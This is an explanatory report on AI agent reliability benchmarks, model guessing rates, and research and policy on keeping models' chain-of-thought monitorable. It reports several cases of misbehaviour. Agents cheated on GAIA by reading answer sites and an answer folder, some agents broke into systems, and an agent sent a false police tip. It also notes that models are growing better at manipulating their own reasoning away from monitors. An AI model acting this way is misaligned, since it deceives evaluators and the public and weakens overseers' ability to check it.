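- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm could follow.

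They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) and mid-2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

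Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether it had broken any rules. The overall score is a plain average:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{consistency} + \text{predictability} + \text{robustness}}{3}$$

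Safety is left out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents that handle refund requests might both succeed on 80% of attempts. Agent A has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the requests and always fails on the rest. If each agent tries every request five times, Agent A's chance of succeeding at least once on a given request is $1 - 0.2^5$, or 99.97%, but its chance of succeeding all five times is $0.8^5$, or 32.8%.

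| | Average accuracy | Requests solved at least once in five | Requests solved five times in five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% | 0.36 |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |

Agent A is more useful if something can check its attempts, as Lean checks proofs, and keep a good one. Agent B is safer to run unsupervised, because the airline can learn which requests the agent fails on and send those to a person.

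The last column uses the study's measure of outcome consistency. If a share $p$ of the attempts at a task succeed, the task scores $(2p - 1)^2$, and the agent's score is the average over all its tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half succeed. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the February 2026 preprint had a faulty version of this formula that gave zero to any task whose attempts did not all agree. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. They are still a little too high, because five attempts can agree by luck. Agent A, whose true value is 0.36, would average about 0.49 with five attempts per task.

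### What improved and what didn't

On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability, and the most reliable one has an accuracy of 74.6%. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, because one of the benchmarks has only 26 tasks. On GAIA alone, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists two agents with accuracies of 25.7% and 76.2% that both score 0.82 for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

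This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Most agents, including the weakest, already recovered well from tool failures and format changes, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. This may be because a tool failure usually comes with an error message, while a misread instruction doesn't.

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they know more ways to do a task. That may be right, but low accuracy can also produce high consistency, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) ties for the highest outcome consistency (0.84). An agent that is learning to do a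 task will usually go through a stage when it succeeds only sometimes, so its consistency can fall before it rises. Reliance on written steps also changes direction as model size increases, first rising and then falling.

Sampling settings could also have affected the comparison by causing some of the variation in newer models. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but companies don't allow this for reasoning models, so those ran on their default settings.

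The improvement in calibration also may not mean that agents have become better at judging their own work, because the calibration score can rise with accuracy alone. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. If an agent says it is 90% confident after every task and its accuracy is 50%, its calibration score is 1 − |0.9 − 0.5|, or 0.60. If its accuracy rises to 80%, the score becomes 0.90, although its self-assessment has not changed. The same happens with the Brier score, which the study uses to measure predictability as a whole. If the agent states a confidence of $c$, a success scores $1 - (1 - c)^2$ and a failure scores $1 - c^2$, and the study averages these scores over all the tasks. For the agent that always says 90%, the average rises from 0.59 to 0.83. The calibration and Brier scores therefore both depend on accuracy,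 although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

Discrimination is harder to improve through higher accuracy alone. It is the AUROC of an agent's confidence for telling its successes from its failures, so an agent that always states 90% confidence scores 0.5 however accurate it is. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which of its answers to check. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated or got worse in some of the newest models. Some of the progress in calibration is still real. Older models were badly overconfident, while Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Rising accuracy alone would explain that underconfidence only if the model's stated confidence had not kept pace.

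Agents have become better at following rules. The least accurate agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks, and the most accurate broke none in 99%. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stops mattering how it fails. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

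### Guessing

The study doesn't include the flagship models of autumn 2026, but narrower tests do. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, gives a model one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. It also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which measures guessing:

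$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21).

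The table compares guessing with the company's general capability index, using results from October and November 2026 for models at high or maximum effort:

| Model | Capability index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra just above Gemini 4 Carbon for capability, but Astra guesses more than five times as often when it doesn't know. This gap in guessing is much wider than capability could explain, so it probably reflects how the two companies trained their models. A company that needs a reference tool for its lawyers might reasonably prefer a Gemini model to a more capable one that guesses more. The index gives a 5% weight to not guessing (Artificial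 Analysis, 2026), so its capability scores aren't fully separate from the guessing rates.

A model doesn't need to be capable to have a low guessing rate. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. But a developer can reduce guessing without making the model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was higher, at 59%, but Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions between its tests of the two Astra models, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

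### Cheating

An agent can also raise its accuracy by cheating. While checking their GAIA results, the Princeton researchers found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that listed the answers. They blocked the common sites before running the final tests.

The agents could also reach a folder that held the correct answers, and some file paths revealed the name of the benchmark. The researchers fixed both problems too. An agent that looks up answers will seem more accurate than it is, and probably more consistent, because the listed answer is the same on every attempt.

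### Do safety benchmarks just measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. For each of dozens of models, the researchers combined scores on standard capability tests into one number, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed that number. Many followed it closely, so a company could train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on measures that don't rise automatically with capability.

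The same kind of test on Princeton's 15 agents, with accuracy standing in for capability, gives these correlations:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

Most of the overall figure comes from the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even when an agent always states the same confidence. Consistency and robustness follow accuracy much less closely, so reliability may still need separate work.

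The wide range of models also raises the correlation, because agents with 17% accuracy differ from agents with 80% in almost every way. Among the six most accurate agents, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is only about 0.3. Six agents are too few for a precise estimate, but this comparison is closer to the choice most users face, since they rarely consider a model from early 2024.

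Across the 15 agents, an extra 10 percentage points of accuracy goes with only about 0.026 more reliability, even though the correlation is 0.92. The correlation doesn't show what caused the improvement. The more capable models are also newer, and their developers may have trained them harder to follow rules and admit doubt. The correlation could be just as high if that training had produced all the gains in reliability.

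A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is valuable, because a benchmark that measured only noise would also correlate weakly. And a problem that gets steadily worse as models improve will correlate strongly with capability, even though it will need the most separate work.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, and could be calibrated by always stating full confidence. They reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do. This is a good answer for now, but it gets weaker on any task as accuracy approaches 100%.

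Comparing different models can't settle how much separate work is needed to make them reliable. A better test would be to train one copy of a model for reliability, train another for the same length of time on ordinary tasks, and compare both on reliability and accuracy. Neither the Princeton study nor the commercial rankings include this comparison.

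## Which research programmes put reliability before scale, and who would bear the cost?

Researchers in several programmes have argued for AI whose reasoning people can check, even if it is weaker or slower to build. One programme produced a research tool that people use, and another helped persuade developers to test how readable their models' reasoning is. None seems to have led a major developer to release a weaker model for the sake of readable reasoning. A developer that did so would bear most of the loss, while much of the benefit would go to everyone else, so recent proposals increasingly rely on shared rules.

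### Ought and Elicit

In 2022 the nonprofit Ought argued that developers should supervise how an AI system works instead of rewarding its results. In a process-based system, people split a long task into short steps they understand, and they supervise each one. Developers of an outcome-based system change any part of it in whatever way improves the final score.

If someone asked whether iron supplements would help them, a process-based system would first establish which supplement and which benefit they meant, then search for studies. It would check each study, keep only randomised trials on similar people, and summarise those. Ought compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its plan and its parts, without having watched many similar telescopes succeed.

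Ought expected this approach to make AI more capable at some tasks. For example, a developer can't train a model on the outcomes of vaccine forecasts that take thirty years to grade, but people can judge the short steps that lead to each forecast. Ought also expected the approach to be safer, because a system that learns from outcomes will eventually find ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

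The approach gives up some performance wherever outcomes are easy to measure. Ought conceded that on any single metric "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training". In computer vision and language processing, researchers had started with structured systems, then dropped them for end-to-end ones that worked much better. Ought hoped that good process-based systems would reduce the pressure to switch to end-to-end training elsewhere, and thought a small amount of outcome training would be tolerable.

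Ought tried to prove its argument with a product, a research assistant called Elicit. During 2021 it built Elicit into a tool for reviewing scientific literature, made of separate language-model tasks such as searching, summarising and classifying. About 1,500 people used it each month, and it became a separate company in 2023. People will evidently use a system made of steps they can check, but this is a limited test of Ought's argument because the language models that carried out the steps came from ordinary end-to-end training. The supervision covered how Elicit combined the models and left their internal reasoning as opaque as before.

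One reader asked whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities. Ought replied that if Elicit were useful enough to do that, it would be just as useful for safety research. This shows that the two effects would grow together, but not that the benefit to safety would be larger. Ought planned to make it larger by concentrating on safety researchers, but admitted it was not yet doing this well.

### Would such a system get anything done?

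The most detailed objection comes from the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He addresses a version proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In that version, a model thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. People check some of the proposals before anyone acts on them. Training adjusts only the thinking that led to the proposal, and never rewards the model for what happens after someone acts on it. Byrnes agrees that this would stop developers from accidentally rewarding harmful actions that happened to work.

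He thinks the loss in performance would be enormous once models are very capable. A model designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. That may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a million others that sound equally sensible. Even an audit that rejected 99.9% of the useless questions would let about 1,000 through. Because the model is trained only to satisfy the audit, its training would not favour the one question that helps.

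Byrnes raises a similar problem about learning, with the example of a model that asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't see whether the model is really unsure, so training favours requests that look sensible, whether or not the model needs the answers. The method also rules out good moves that no supervisor can understand, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in a famous game of Go. Byrnes concludes that the alignment tax is "potentially infinite", meaning that such a system might never do anything significant.

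He qualifies this argument heavily. It assumes that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, much as a brain learns during its lifetime, and he says it may not carry over to language models. He also thinks that the tax may be zero or negative for the systems of the time. He is not criticising Ought's version, which he takes to depend on limiting the hidden computation in each step. But one of his remarks does apply to it, which is that if each step involved very little hidden computation, he would stop worrying about the danger and start doubting that the system could do much.

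The best reply is that a model that has learned engineering from a vast amount of text doesn't choose its questions at random, so the audit only has to steer proposals that are mostly sensible already. The model can also explain the background to the auditor, and another model can help check it. Ought could add that no outcome-trained system exists for tasks whose outcomes nobody can measure, so there is no baseline for measuring any loss in performance.

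This reply works better for long-range forecasts than for software, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. For tasks like that, developers of leading reasoning models chose to train mainly on outcomes.

### Thinking like a person, or only like a scientist

Conjecture, a London company, went further than Ought. In 2023 its founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation", which means building systems that solve problems in the kind of steps a person would take. Such systems should also fail in the ways people fail, so that users could predict their limits. They would deliberately lack abilities that depend on inhuman reasoning, such as the ability to find AlphaGo's move. Conjecture doesn't seem to have published a system that shows how much ability this approach would lose, so the idea remains largely untested.

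In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world but have no goals and take no actions. One part would form theories to account for what it observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked why Jordan secretly stayed late, it might give a 60% chance that Jordan wanted the credit and list the evidence for and against. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system.

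A system that takes no actions can't book a flight or fix a program, and developers now earn much of their money from agents that do. Bengio answers that a Scientist AI could still supervise agents made by others. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

That shifts some of the burden to whoever runs the agent, because each check takes computation and some harmless actions will look dangerous to the guard. If the guard wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, independently of each other, an agent that needed 100 such actions per task would finish only about 37% of its tasks without interruption ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). LawZero would have to make such mistakes very rare before a company would accept the guard voluntarily.

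### Keeping what is already readable

Korbak and colleagues asked for much less in 2025. They wanted developers to preserve the monitorability of existing models' reasoning, not to build a new kind of AI. They proposed that developers agree on tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. A developer might, for instance, release an earlier version of a model if later training had made its reasoning harder to monitor.

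They also warned against promising to preserve readable reasoning in all circumstances. They thought a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning steps if this made a model behave much better and only slightly harder to monitor. They did not ask developers to show the reasoning to users, since that could create legal or reputational pressure to make it look safe, which would make it less reliable as evidence.

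This flexibility probably explains how researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta could all sign the paper. It also means the paper never specifies how much performance a developer should give up. In his November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), by then at OpenAI, again urged developers to use monitorability measures when deciding on training and release.

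### Three answers about cost

Some researchers think reliability can bring enough other benefits to justify the effort. Ought made that claim for tasks without measurable outcomes. CoT Gradient, a training method in which models learn only through written reasoning, could also support this view if it taught models more general skills, because developers would then want it even if they didn't value reliability. So far it has only matched the accuracy of ordinary training, so companies have no commercial reason to switch.

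Others accept that putting reliability first has drawbacks but think it worthwhile. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation needed to run a smaller model with long reasoning instead of a larger model. In an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, asked what would happen if people judged AI as they judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. But regulators impose the same safety standards on all airlines, so a careful airline doesn't lose its passengers to a careless one.

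Some people worry that competition will defeat any costly method. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model that stopped reasoning in human language might perform about as well for less money. Every developer might prefer that all models stay readable, but each might still abandon readable reasoning for fear that a rival will.

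The argument becomes clearer with some symbols. Let $t$ be what it costs a developer to keep its model's reasoning readable, $p$ what the developer itself gains from doing so, and $s$ what everyone else gains. The developer will do it unprompted only if $p > t$. Society as a whole benefits whenever $p + s > t$. Coordination is needed in between:

$$p < t < p + s$$

Suppose readable reasoning costs a company $100 million a year, saves it $30 million by catching faults early, and spares everyone else $200 million of harm. Without outside pressure, the company would drop it to save a net $70 million, leaving everyone else $200 million worse off.

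A shared rule can also reduce $t$. Part of $t$ comes from losing customers to cheaper rivals, and that loss largely disappears if the rivals have to follow the same rule. The rest is mostly the cost of computation, which would mean higher prices or slower answers for users. A national rule would still leave developers exposed to competitors abroad.

Delaney and colleagues say that the choice between voluntary agreements, national policy and international treaties depends on how large the tax is. Nobody knows its size yet, so they recommend steps that make sense whether it is large or small. They want developers to publish monitorability tests, governments to prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers to look for ways to monitor models that no longer reason in words, in case efforts to keep reasoning readable fail.

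### OpenAI's chief scientist asks for limits

In September 2026 a senior figure at OpenAI made much the same case. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He attributed this partly to models now mixing their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. He added that models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and that better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

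Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general. If he is right, any capability lost to monitoring should be weighed against the progress lost without reliable monitoring, because a developer that can't check its models would have to hold them back. This argument holds only if developers do hold models back when they lack that confidence.

He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But he doesn't think one company's restraint is enough. He wants the safety policies that companies now write for themselves to become required standards enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

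In the same essay, Pachocki repeats the competition argument for carrying on, even though he believes the restraint is necessary. He argues that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI, and that OpenAI has to work towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had published another post alongside the essay, which said that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since records began in January 2025.

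A week later, the leaders of the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes their new position as putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost. That was a change for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had earlier written of AI progress that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". He had hoped to do so by making models' internals understandable before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. Huamani and Chan list obstacles to a slowdown, including rivalry with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. They also report that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. If safety was the main reason, the delay is a real commercial sacrifice, but it does not directly affect how readable OpenAI's models are.

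### What the law could require

A legal duty would place the burden on every developer it covers. *Suspicious Minds* (2026), by the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter and published by the legal site Lawfare, argues that developers must not gain capability by making AI harder to scrutinise, because people can't hold anyone to account for systems they can't monitor. Taken literally, this principle would rule out a promising but unreadable design, whereas Korbak and colleagues would let a developer weigh the design's promise against its risks.

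They start from a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into computer systems. In another incident, an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department. Investigators would want to know whether the agent believed the tip, was following somebody's instructions, or made it up to complete its task. The action looks the same in each case, so the agent's written reasoning may be the best evidence of why it sent the tip. Investigators would still need to check that reasoning against other records, since models often leave out what influenced them.

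US states mostly require less than this. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence to keep. A developer could therefore report an incident on time but no longer have the reasoning text that would explain it. Storing that text would cost far less than making a model reason more openly, so it seems a sensible place for lawmakers to start.

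The European Union comes closest to asking directly about readable reasoning. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that might pose very serious risks. Constantin points out that this turns what the 2025 position paper requested into a filing with a regulator. The code's examples of relevant information include whether people find a model's chain of thought less legible. Winter advised the AI Office on the code as a legal expert, according to LawAI, the institute he directs.

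Under the code, developers should report a decline in legibility, but the code doesn't forbid one. Legibility is also a weak substitute for faithfulness. Even so, a developer that has to explain a decline to a regulator has some reason to avoid it.

### Pledges and practice

Developers have been better at keeping promises to measure monitorability than promises to restrain themselves. OpenAI has released data and code for its monitorability tests and added results to the published documentation of earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5.4 thinking. Other developers have done less or taken different steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. Each indicator has been reported by at least one leading developer,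 but none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has reported all four. Each could apparently disclose more without harm, since rivals have already reported the indicators it omits.

The promise to leave reasoning alone has been hard to keep. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry association, says that developers should not train chains of thought to look nice, all else being equal. That qualification matters because developers who are behind a competitor usually have other pressures to weigh. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed some models' reasoning to graders during training.

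OpenAI made an early choice to protect the reasoning by hiding o1's chains of thought from users. Pachocki says that stopping rivals from copying the model was only a secondary reason. Much of the burden fell on users, who could not read the reasoning themselves, while OpenAI gained some protection from competitors.

The newest promises are too recent to judge. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

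DeepSeek's use of a language reward for R1 is still the clearest case of a developer accepting lower performance for readable reasoning. The loss was small, and the reward was meant to help readers. It did nothing to ensure that the text reflected how R1 reached its answers. OpenAI may also have given up some performance by not training on its models' reasoning, but it's hard to say how much. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and released the model anyway.

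Developers may have privately rejected designs with unreadable reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would make such decisions visible to outsiders. Companies would report, with outside verification, roughly how many computations in a row their models can perform without writing anything readable. The reports would cover products and unreleased prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside experts would regularly review the companies' evidence and run their own tests.

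Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and to say roughly how much of its research goes into designs that could hide more reasoning. Companies would have to reveal some trade secrets, though verifiers could rely on staff interviews and whistleblower reports without seeing the designs. Including prototypes should make restraint cheaper, because a company that abandons an unreadable design early hasn't yet paid to train a leading model with it.
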